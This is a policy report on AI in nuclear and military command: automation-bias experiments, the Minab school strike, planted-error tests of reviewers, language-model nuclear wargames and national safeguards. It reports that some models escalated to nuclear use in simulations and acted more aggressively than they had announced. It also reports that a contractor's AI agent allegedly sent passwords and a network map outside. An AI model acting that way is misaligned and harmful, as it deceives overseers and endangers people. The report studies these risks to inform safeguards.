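Experiments can measure how often people defer to a machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 members of the public, rather than military officers, in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain.

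The participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds in which they learned whether they were right, they saw ten more aircraft, partly or wholly obscured, for ten or seven seconds each. In most rounds they then received advice, which the researchers had made right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI, and the researchers described it either as extensively tested and trained or as still in training.

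Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice, but that figure understates how readily they gave way. If the advice was right half the time, as the design suggests, it was no better than a coin toss and would have contradicted the participant's first answer in about half the rounds, however skilled the participant was. Participants had no reason to change their answer when the advice agreed with it, so they probably gave way in nearly half of the disagreements (0.23 / 0.5 = 46%).

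Changing their answers was not necessarily irrational. The participants did not know that the advice was random, and in practice they had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing. They therefore had good reason to listen to an adviser with extensive training. The rate of switching reflects both automation bias and reasonable doubt about their own judgment.

Whether participants favored human or AI advice depended on how the researchers described the adviser's training. They switched more often for a human than for an AI when the adviser was described as well trained, but more often for the AI when the adviser was described as still in training.

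People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Most national leaders are probably closer to the moderate group than to the most knowledgeable one. However, the gap between those two groups is only nine percentage points, and the researchers did not assign people their knowledge of AI, so something else about the experts may explain their caution.

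Horowitz and Kahn defend testing members of the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect those personnel to perform differently. But trained operators might well be more than 53% accurate, which would change how much advice they needed. The argument also makes the study more relevant to a warning crew than to a president. The AI in this experiment only named a side. A language model could also give reasons and answer questions, which might expose a weak conclusion or make it more persuasive, and the experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

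### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Michigan Public (2026) reported a higher early count of 165 or more, and quoted an unnamed US official as saying that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. The Associated Press (2026) also reported that at least one American missile struck the school. The US government had not formally accepted responsibility by the time of these reports.

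Strong evidence indicates that the target data were old. The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Commercial satellite images show walls and entrances separating it from the base by 2017, and painted walls and a football pitch by 2018. Officials told Bloomberg that American analysts had noted the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. The fullest summary of Bloomberg's investigation is NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*.

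The Pentagon also acknowledges using AI to plan strikes in the war on Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that Palantir's Maven Smart System combined sensor data into one picture, found the unit best placed to strike each target and drafted options for the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack.

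AI's part in this strike is less certain. More than two dozen current and former officials told Bloomberg anonymously that Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day. They also said that some staff relied on Maven too much because they expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

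Anthropic's model Claude works with Maven, but accounts of its role conflict. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that none of the reporting establishes that an AI decided by itself to attack a school.

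In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, written in March before Bloomberg's findings, Albergotti (2026) says the site had probably been on a target list that analysts built up over decades. His sources were former officers and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. He writes that human reviewers would have checked the targets again in the last day or two before a strike, but with old information they had little reason to doubt this one. He thinks AI would have been less likely to make the mistake, because even an internet search could have found the school.

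The two accounts are mostly compatible. The error began when people did not update a record, and if Bloomberg's sources are right, it went uncorrected partly because other people thought the software would catch it. A planner working from the same database without Maven might well have chosen the same target.

People were therefore in the loop, probably at several points, and nothing in the reporting suggests that they lacked the authority to refuse. But they lacked independent information, because they would have checked the recommendation against the same record it was based on. Some of them also seem to have misunderstood what the software did. The order for a massive first assault left them short of time to settle the targets. The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and no specialist from those teams reviewed the site, although the rules didn't require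 such a review.

The Pentagon's findings could change this account. In mid-October 2026 a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites officials who described it as nearly complete for months. The House and Senate drafts of the next defence bill would both press the Pentagon to hand over the report. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN fact-finding mission, which is not a court, found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a war crime.

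Nuclear war plans also contain targets that people chose in advance from databases. If one of those records were out of date, a president who picked a prepared plan would be even less likely to notice than the reviewers were before Minab.

### Distrust, and how to change it

People can also trust a machine too little. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) warns that operators may distrust a system entirely and hesitate when speed is critical. A crew that ignored a correct missile warning because last month's was false would be exercising control badly. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who were better at identifying aircraft in practice changed their answers less often after AI advice. Those with a perfect practice score changed them 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong. Their confidence did no harm when the advice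 was random, but with an excellent adviser they would have given more wrong answers because of it.

Supporters of AI advice can fairly say that people can learn to use it better. The Patriot crews trusted their system partly because the Army taught them to, so the Army could presumably have taught them when to doubt it. Horowitz and Kahn also found that among people who were unsure of their own skill, those who knew more about AI used its advice better. When advice led them to change an answer, the change was right about half the time for those who knew least and nearly 70% of the time for those who knew most. This suggests training could help, although the study compared different people rather than following the same people through a course.

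The design of the screen matters too. The New York Times reported in June that the officials who chose the target at Minab had used seven-year-old satellite imagery. A display that put the date of the newest image beside the recommendation would have given a reviewer a reason to stop. Palantir has since reportedly changed its software to recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. That could prevent a similar mistake, but it might also strengthen the belief that the software catches everything.

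Designers can also make it easier for officers to refuse as Petrov did. He had a second source to consult, knew his system's weaknesses, and was responsible for judging the warning as well as passing it on. A command system could give every warning officer the same advantages, and treat a refusal as a request for another check instead of disobedience. This works best for a state that has time to wait. A state that believes it must launch its silo missiles before they are destroyed may not have time for extra checks.

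### Testing reviewers with planted errors

How often people overrule the software is weak evidence of whether they are in control, though officials might cite their overrides to show that they are, and critics might cite an approval rate near 100% to show that they aren't. Suppose the software is right 99% of the time. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of its recommendations, and one who never looked at them would approve 100%. Over 200 recommendations, the perfect reviewer has a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of meeting no errors and so approving every one. If the software is right 99.9% of the time, that chance rises to 82%.

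A better test is to plant errors. The organisers of an exercise give reviewers a mixture of sound recommendations and deliberately wrong ones, without saying which are which, and count how many of each the reviewers reject. The table shows what four imaginary reviewers would typically do in an exercise with 20 planted errors and 80 sound recommendations. Its first column of figures assumes that 1% of recommendations in daily work are wrong.

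| Reviewer | Approval rate in daily work | Planted errors refused, of 20 | Sound advice refused, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses one in a hundred at random | 99% | 0 | 1 |
| Checks carefully | 99% | 18 | 0 |
| Distrusts the machine | 50% | 18 | 40 |

The careful reviewer and the random one approve at the same rate, so planted errors are needed to tell them apart. The last column is also needed, because a reviewer who distrusts the machine catches as many errors as the careful one but rejects half of the good advice.

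The exercise should include a second group that sees the same data without any recommendation. If people miss 50% of the errors with the software and 30% without it, the software is making them less careful. If both groups miss 50%, the task is hard, and removing the software would not help. Some of the errors should also appear in the second source, to test whether reviewers notice when the two sources agree too closely.

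Officers who know that an exercise contains planted errors will check more carefully than they would on an ordinary night, so the results will probably overstate how well they catch errors. Spreading a few errors over many exercises would reduce the problem. Planting them in the live warning system would be more realistic but risky. In 1979, simulated attack data reached the live displays and fighters took off.

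Saltini and Pan propose a calculation that could use the results. They would set a ceiling on the risk of an accidental launch, for example one in ten million a year, and estimate the chance that every safeguard fails in turn after AI invents data about a threat. One of the figures they need is the chance that human operators will check the source and find the error, which planted errors could help to measure. Suppose the software invents an attack once in ten years, and automatic checks catch 99% of these errors. To stay under the ceiling, the staff could miss no more than one in 10,000 of the rest, even if every miss led to a launch:

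0.1 × 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.0000001 a year.

By the rule of three, the staff would have to catch about 30,000 planted errors without a miss to show that they are that good. At 1,000 a year, this would take 30 years, and the software would change many times in that period. Twenty planted errors could still expose a reviewer who approves everything, and a government that found one would know that the human control it had promised did not exist at that step.

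The president would be the hardest person to test. Presidents don't take part in the military's nuclear exercises, according to Lowther and McGiffin, and no president would sit through thousands of trials. Ten cases in an afternoon, two or three of them wrong, would be too few to give a reliable error rate. But they would let a president practise asking what a warning is based on and find out how convincing a wrong one can be.

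## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Since 2024, researchers have asked language models to lead imaginary countries or advise real ones in simulated crises, and recorded their choices. The results depend so much on the design of the game that the same model almost always launched nuclear weapons in one study and almost never chose to in another.

### The first experiments

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published a wargame in which eight copies of a language model each ran a country with its own history and aims. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes and reuses this design. On each of 14 simulated days, the copies chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and a language model then described the state of the world for the next day. Each simulation started with either a neutral situation,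 an invasion or a cyberattack. Rivera's team tested five models, ran each simulation ten times, and scored actions from −2 for the most peaceful to 60 for nuclear escalation.

According to Elbaum and Panter, all five models escalated at first and none de-escalated over the course of a game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results more cautiously, reporting that most models escalated and that arms races ended in nuclear use in rare cases. Both report that nobody could predict when a model would escalate. GPT-4-Base escalated most, and it was the only model whose developer had not trained it further by rewarding answers that people preferred. Such training may encourage restraint, though a single model without it is weak evidence.

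The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human national-security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, quotes their finding that the models' responses "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario". Later summaries sometimes omit "can be". The game had no nuclear options, as Jensen and colleagues point out, so it doesn't show whether models are quicker than people to use nuclear weapons.

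### Twenty-one games between three models

In the best-known nuclear study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

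On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 actions that ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each rung a value, up to 1,000 for full nuclear war, but showed the models only the descriptions. The side that chose the higher rung generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Any action at the nuclear levels had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that pushed it up by one to three rungs. The opponent saw the result but couldn't tell that it was an accident.

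The table shows how often each model reached three levels. The percentages are out of 14, because a game against itself counts twice.

| Model | Nuclear use or higher | Threat to destroy cities or higher | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose full nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident in the simulation escalated a less extreme action it had chosen, although the word "chose" is used for full war in some of the paper's footnotes.

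Robert Peters cited this study for the claim that AI models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated conflicts. Payne gives 95% in one place as the share of games in which both sides at least hinted at using nuclear weapons, and in another as the share in which at least one side used them. Both can be right, since the percentages for each model fit 20 games out of 21 in both cases. In the one game without nuclear use, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

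The second figure may be slightly too high. A threat to destroy cities is higher on the ladder than a first nuclear strike, so a model that made the threat counts as having reached the level of nuclear use even if nobody fired. Payne mentions three such threats that came before any nuclear strike. If those threats were made in three different games and no strike followed, the true count would be 17 of 21 games, or 81%.

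The models wrote about 780,000 words explaining their choices. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but at the higher levels it went further than announced at least 60% of the time. Gemini wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." The reasoning in these explanations may not have caused the choices. Payne had the models write their assessments first and fed those assessments into the decision, which makes a connection more likely. But in games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often described accurately how badly it was doing and then carried on as before.

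The forecasts are relevant to Peters's proposal to use language models to predict how an enemy would react. Claude was the most accurate, with an average error of 85 points on the ladder. But between 6% and 11% of each model's forecasts were too low by at least 200 points, which is more than the distance between all-out conventional war and a nuclear test fired as a warning. In one of these errors, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear threats as a bluff just before GPT-5.2 attacked. The models were also predicting other language models, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well they would predict the leaders of China.

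### What deadlines changed

Nine of the 21 games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew about, though half of these games ended in a decisive win well before the deadline. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. It reached the level of nuclear use in one sixth of all its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline against other models, but only two of six with one, partly because it expected GPT-5.2 to stay restrained.

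In one of these games, whoever held more territory after turn 15 would win an entire rare-earth mining concession. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Claude had predicted another conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

The deadline may not explain all of this change, because Payne used different scenarios for the games with and without deadlines. Two of the four deadline scenarios also told the models that their state or government was about to be destroyed, and Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the two effects. The mineral contest is better evidence that time pressure matters, since nobody's survival was at stake and GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both of its games. A cleaner test would run the same scenario with and without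 a deadline. The result would matter for real nuclear command, where a president may have six minutes to decide.

### The same question, asked five times

Payne played few matchups more than once in the same scenario, so the study can't show how often a game would go differently if repeated. Jensen and colleagues, who work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and at the AI company Scale AI, designed their benchmark partly to measure this. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern a crisis or war. In these 76, a model advises one of the nine nuclear-armed states and picks one of five options: don't escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. The researchers asked each of eight models every question five times, shuffling the options each time, and collected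 about 380,000 answers across all 151 scenarios.

In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. ERNIE, from China's Baidu, did so least often, and GLM, also Chinese, most often. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose "no escalation" more often than any other model, in 58% of its answers, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

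The most worrying result is how often the models' answers changed between runs. Models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek the figure was 42%. A president advised to threaten nuclear war would want to know that asking again might have produced different advice.

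The models' answers also depended on which state they were advising. On average, they chose nuclear options three times as often for North Korea as for the United States. This may reflect the states' different doctrines rather than bias. Pakistan, which came second, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But an earlier benchmark by Jensen and other colleagues, which covered foreign policy in general, found that models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. A government could not assume from either study that a model advising it would show restraint.

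Payne's figure of 95% and the benchmark's 2% are less far apart than they look, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. The average game in Payne's study had about 16 turns, and so about 31 decisions by the two players. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, at least one side would use nuclear weapons in

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

of games. The rest of the difference probably comes from the scenarios, the rules and the models. A low rate for each answer is therefore less reassuring than it sounds if a headquarters plans to consult a model many times during a crisis.

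### Languages, instructions and settings

Touchent, a researcher in Paris, tested whether the language of a question changes a model's answer. In this game only one of two countries has nuclear weapons, and the model advises that country in the final round. A launch destroys the rival, guarantees victory and carries no risk of retaliation. The instructions do not mention civilians or morality. The game has three versions: the model's country is losing badly, the two countries are level, or the model's country has almost certainly won already, so a launch would be unnecessary. Touchent put each version to nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, 30 times in each language.

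GPT-5.2 launched at least 93% of the time in every version and language, although the same model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Three other models behaved much like it, and a fourth, Gemini 3 Flash, also launched in most runs. The three Claude models launched less often, especially in Japanese. When Claude Sonnet 4.6's country had already won, it launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the 30 Japanese runs. By the rule of three, its true launch rate in Japanese could still be as high as about 10%.

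Using a language other than English could reduce or increase launches. In the version where victory was already assured, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of runs in English, 13% in Japanese, and 100% in French and Portuguese.

The language a model reasons in seems to matter more than the language of the question. Touchent gave Claude Sonnet English instructions and told it to reason in either English or Japanese. It launched far less often when it reasoned in Japanese, and its Japanese reasoning often mentioned the moral cost of killing civilians, which the instructions had left out. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing links nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. That is plausible but unproven, and because a Claude model translated the instructions, differences in the translation may explain some of the effect. Telling the model to write its analysis in English, the language it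 was already using, more than doubled how often it launched, which may matter more to a military user than the effect of Japanese.

A few words can make a model more aggressive, but changes to its instructions or settings can also make it less so. Elbaum and Panter reran Rivera's game from the neutral start with Mistral-7B, a small model whose developer had given it little safety training, and ran ten simulations of each change. The average escalation score fell by about half when they told the model to write down ways of de-escalating before it acted. It also fell by about half when they lowered the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. An instruction to balance its objectives against the risks cut the score by 28%, while a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%.

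The table gives the size of some of these changes.

| Change | Model and measure | Before | After | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise North Korea instead of the United States | Eight models, nuclear threat or use | 10% | 31% | Jensen and colleagues |
| Ask in Japanese instead of English, with the countries level | Claude Sonnet 4.6, launches | 93% | 17% | Touchent |
| Add an instruction to reason in English, with victory safe | Claude Sonnet 4.6, launches | 40% | 93% | Touchent |
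| Change that instruction to Japanese | Claude Sonnet 4.6, launches | 93% | 37% | Touchent |
| Ask for ways to de-escalate first | Mistral-7B, average escalation score | 6.4 | 2.8 | Elbaum and Panter |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.01 | Mistral-7B, average escalation score | 6.4 | 3.3 | Elbaum and Panter |

Jensen and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they added sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This made only three of the eight models significantly more likely to choose nuclear options, by at most about eight percentage points.

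Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, since users can control escalation with little effort. Their experiment does show that a model's default behaviour can differ from its behaviour in use. But it covers one small model, and ten simulations are too few to estimate how often rare events happen. The model took no nuclear action in any of the ten simulations with the de-escalation instruction, which rules out only a rate above about one simulation in four. Instructions can also make a model more likely to escalate. Staff who expect an attack could write instructions that stress resolve, and might not notice how much they had changed the model's advice.

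Lowering the temperature has a different drawback. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 55% of runs and diplomacy in 45%. At the lowest temperature, it might recommend the threat every time, and the staff would no longer see that it had been almost as likely to recommend diplomacy.

Elbaum and Panter also measured only how far countries escalated, and they acknowledge that their game cannot show whether the countries achieved their other aims. A model could score very well by giving in to every demand. An adviser needs to help a president avoid war without inviting an attack, and a lower escalation score does not show that a model can do both.

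### From games to real command

Players may take risks in a wargame that they would never take in a war, because nobody dies. This is a serious reason to doubt conclusions drawn from human players, but a weaker one for language models, which would have nothing to lose in a real war either. Payne suggests that the models treated nuclear use so coolly partly because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. Still, a model may respond differently to an obvious game. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Those refusals would offer little protection in a headquarters, where officers could describe a real decision as a planning exercise.

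A more damaging criticism is that the games reward escalation. In Payne's game, a threat to destroy cities gained little territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so using one brought an advantage. In one scenario, the models were told that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In others, they were told that any sign of weakness would lose them their allies. Payne finds it alarming that no model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even a symbolic one, in the whole tournament. But a player has little reason to concede if it has been told that backing down is a disaster and it loses ground by doing so. In Touchent's game, launching was the best move by design. The high rates of nuclear use in both studies therefore show mainly that many models will use nuclear weapons if the rules reward it.

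Real briefings can also be alarmist, and a good adviser would question them. In the scenario that called for nuclear action, Gemini started a full nuclear war on turn 4. Claude noticed that the intelligence came with only moderate confidence and began by returning its forces to their starting positions. Both models read the same warning, so the scenario can't explain the difference. A state choosing an adviser would want to know about that difference, even if neither model's behaviour in the game reliably predicts what it would do in a war.

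People may use nuclear weapons in games as freely as the models do. On ChinaTalk, host Jordan Schneider asked whether human players don't always end up using them on the last day. Pranay Vaddi replied that it depends on the game. Designers who want to study how a war could be stopped after a nuclear strike need someone to launch one, and some people "just like to pretend to use nukes". Chris McGuire also said that recent studies had found AI substantially more prone than humans to use nuclear weapons. None of the three nuclear studies from 2026 had human players, so they can't support that comparison. Payne instead compares the models with real leaders since 1945, who had far more to lose than any player. He acknowledges that the leaders' record may make people look more restrained than they are.

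Developers have also released newer models since these tests. Another objection, in a comment published with the ChinaTalk interview, is that Payne used cheaper models. Touchent's results give some reason to doubt that stronger models are reliably more restrained. When the countries were evenly matched, Claude Opus 4.6, the largest of the three Claude models, never launched in English, while the mid-sized Sonnet launched in 93% of runs. But when their country was losing, Opus launched in 90% of English runs and Haiku, the smallest, in 10%. Newer models might do better than all of them, but someone would have to test each version, because restraint in one is poor evidence of restraint in the next.

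### What human players could settle

The studies give stronger evidence that language models are unpredictable than that they are biased towards escalation. The models' answers changed with the language, the instructions and the state they were advising, and sometimes even when nothing had changed. A steady bias towards force would be easier to deal with, because staff who knew about it could allow for it. The evidence for such a bias comes mostly from games in which escalation was the way to win. In the benchmark, where escalation was not the way to win, the models almost never chose to use nuclear weapons. They chose nuclear threats in up to 22% of answers, but there is no correct answer or human comparison to show whether that is too many.

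Having people play the same games would help to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the player. If officers and officials who played Payne's scenarios under the same rules also used nuclear weapons in about 95% of games, the rules would be the likely cause. If they did so in 70%, the models would look more dangerous than people, at least as players. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size would require about 35 games with each kind of player. The human games would need 70 people, two per game, which a defence ministry could easily afford.

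Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting experts' answers to their questions too. Experts disagree, so researchers would need to survey many of them and should ask the same person some questions again a few weeks later. If experts changed between nuclear and non-nuclear options as often as the models did, the models' inconsistency would be a weaker reason to prefer human advice. Models would still differ from human advisers in that one badly worded instruction could make every headquarters using the same model more aggressive at once.

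A third group should play with a model's advice and be free to ignore it. Governments say they want AI only to inform decisions, so this test is the closest of the three to what they plan. An aggressive model might do little harm if players usually rejected its worst suggestions, and a calmer one could still be dangerous if players stopped thinking for themselves. Even this test could not show how anyone would behave in a real nuclear war, because the players would know it was a game.

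## Safeguards a state can adopt on its own

A government can limit the damage from an AI error without waiting for better experiments or its rivals' agreement. The United States already has reason to do so. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of Strategic Command as saying in March that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission. Some proposed safeguards keep a bad output from reaching the weapons, and some help a crew notice it. Others apply much earlier, when officials review a system, pass a law or sign a contract.

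### Keeping software away from the weapons

The simplest measure is an air gap, which means keeping the systems that carry launch orders on a network with no connection to any network that runs AI. An AI agent outside that network cannot fetch the launch codes or send an order, however badly it behaves, and the safeguard works even if nobody understands the model.

"Air-gapping" can also mean running the AI itself on an isolated network. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) seems to use the term this way when it recommends testing "air-gapped deployments". This protects the model from outside intruders, but it may also put the model on the same side of the gap as the weapons, so a state would need a second gap between the two.

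An air gap can fail because people still carry things across it, including the software updates that isolated networks need. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* reports on a WIRED investigation from October 2026. A contractor allegedly connected a personal AI coding agent to an unclassified Pentagon network, where it ran for about two months with administrator privileges and apparently sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says investigators found the allegations to be without merit. Nobody has claimed that the agent reached the Pentagon's classified networks, which are air-gapped. But a former National Security Agency hacker warned that malicious code could behave normally on an unclassified system and differently once someone moved it to a classified one.

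An air gap also doesn't prevent an AI's errors from misleading people. An officer could still read an AI's mistaken summary to the president over the telephone.

A warning model needs the satellite feed, which a one-way link can supply. In the usual design, an optical fibre has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back. A state could use one to send sensor data to a model without giving the model a way to alter the sensors or the original record. False data can still reach the model through the link. There is also no return channel to report a lost message, so engineers have to send everything more than once.

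Neither measure helps a crew tell whether a warning is true. To do that, the crew needs a second sensor whose data reach them without passing through the same model, since a model that processes data from both sensors could misinterpret both. They also need to see the original readings beside the AI's conclusion, with the time of each reading. In June 1980 the jumping numbers revealed that the attack was false, and at Minab a date on the imagery might have revealed the error. The display is cheap, but officers in a hurry may look only at the conclusion. Showing them the readings a few seconds earlier would probably help, but it would delay the conclusion by those seconds.

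### What crews and presidents can practise

The two-person rule protects better against a reckless officer than against a convincing but wrong AI summary, because two officers who read the same summary may make the same mistake. A commander can restore some of the protection by giving one officer the AI's conclusion and the other only the sensor data.

This makes it more likely that one of them will doubt a real attack. If each wrongly doubts 2% of real warnings, at least one will doubt about 4% of them. It is therefore better to treat a disagreement as a reason for another check than as a veto.

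Exercises with the AI switched off address the gradual loss of skills. Patriot crews lost skills they had stopped practising, and warning crews who always have an AI to sort their data could lose the ability to sort it themselves. A headquarters that runs a full shift without the software every month would find out whether its people can still do the work. However, these shifts prepare crews only for an AI that has visibly stopped working. The same crews also need exercises with planted errors, to prepare them for an AI that is running smoothly but is wrong.

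Longer decision time protects against more causes of error than anything else in this list. A false alarm of a missile attack eventually becomes obvious because no warheads arrive. A president who has decided in advance not to launch until a warhead explodes would not launch because of a false report of incoming missiles, whether it came from an AI, a faulty chip or radar echoes off the Moon. The government could also lower the alert level of its silo missiles, for example by storing the warheads separately, so that nobody could launch them within minutes.

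At a Federation of American Scientists roundtable in February 2026, one panellist argued that delay itself can calm a crisis, because diplomacy through human channels is slow and leaves room for restraint. The Federation contrasts this with the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy, which treats adopting AI as a race.

The drawback is that a real attack might destroy missiles the president could have used, and a state without submarines at sea might reasonably refuse to take that risk. Lowering the alert level also means that in a crisis, each side might rush to put its warheads back on its missiles, and the other could mistake this for preparation to strike. A president's private decision to wait avoids that problem, but a frightened president could quickly abandon it.

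### Reviews, and a number to meet

A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent inspection to find ways a state's nuclear weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), Isabelle Williams calls for a new generation of these reviews in every nuclear-armed country that takes AI into account.

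Williams thinks AI undermines three assumptions behind the older reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before use. She would also extend the review beyond the command system, since AI already supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting. A review of only the launch chain would miss an error that began in an ordinary intelligence unit.

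Reviewers can find a connection that nobody remembers making, or a model that two supposedly independent warning centres both rely on. But their findings apply only to the system as it was on the day of the inspection, and a supplier may change a model many times before the next review. Reviewers also need to understand both AI and nuclear operations. Williams says that the people who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand the models.

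The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a memo by one of its policy fellows, proposes something closer to a routine test. Several Pentagon offices and the agency that maintains US warheads would write a common method for assessing each proposed use of AI. It would measure three things:

- how often the model makes things up, using data like those it would meet in service
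- how far its operators defer to it, in trials where they are tired, distracted or under pressure
- how the model and its operators behave when a team playing the enemy attacks them

The second test is the most valuable, since a crew that catches errors on a quiet day may miss them at 3 a.m. But the memo sets no pass mark, so two officials could disagree about whether the same results justify going ahead. It also puts Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office in charge of applying the method. Both know the systems well, but Strategic Command already calls AI integral to its work, and the AI office exists partly to spread the technology. The independent reviews that Williams wants would be a useful check on them.

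Saltini and Pan propose setting a maximum acceptable risk, an idea they borrow from civil nuclear power. American regulators had decided by 1986 that a reactor should release a large amount of radioactive material less than once in a million years of operation. Operators could then choose how to meet that goal. Saltini and Pan's example of a limit for accidental launches is one in ten million a year. If all nine nuclear-armed states were exactly at that limit, the combined risk would be about one in 1.1 million a year.

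The standard covers the whole system, including people, and limits the combined risk from every way an accident could begin. If there were 50 such ways, a state would have to keep the average risk from each to one in 500 million a year. This makes it much harder to approve small risks one at a time until they add up to a large one.

The standard would also permit removing a person if the calculation showed that this made an accident less likely. Many advocates of human control reject that, and the Pope would keep the person whatever the calculation showed.

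The bigger difficulty is estimating the chance that each safeguard will fail. Analysts have to multiply these estimates, and the result is far too low if several safeguards can fail together. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that such methods are poor at measuring human and organisational failings, and would therefore keep several layers of protection as well. They also accept that states may find the risk impossible to calculate with confidence, but argue that the attempt would at least show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

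### What American law requires

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, is the closest thing to an existing approval process. Under the 2023 version, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development begins and again before the forces receive them. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review, but not the legal review, for an urgent military need. An administration that wants to move quickly can therefore skip the step most likely to stop a bad system, and Congress may learn of the waiver only afterwards.

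The directive does little to safeguard nuclear command. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. That definition does not appear to exempt nuclear warheads, so a nuclear torpedo that chose which port to strike would need approval. But an automated system that launched missiles at targets from a prepared plan might not need it. The Pentagon could argue that people had selected the targets years before, and the directive is more lenient toward weapons that strike only such targets. Software that warns or advises is not a weapon, so the directive doesn't cover it.

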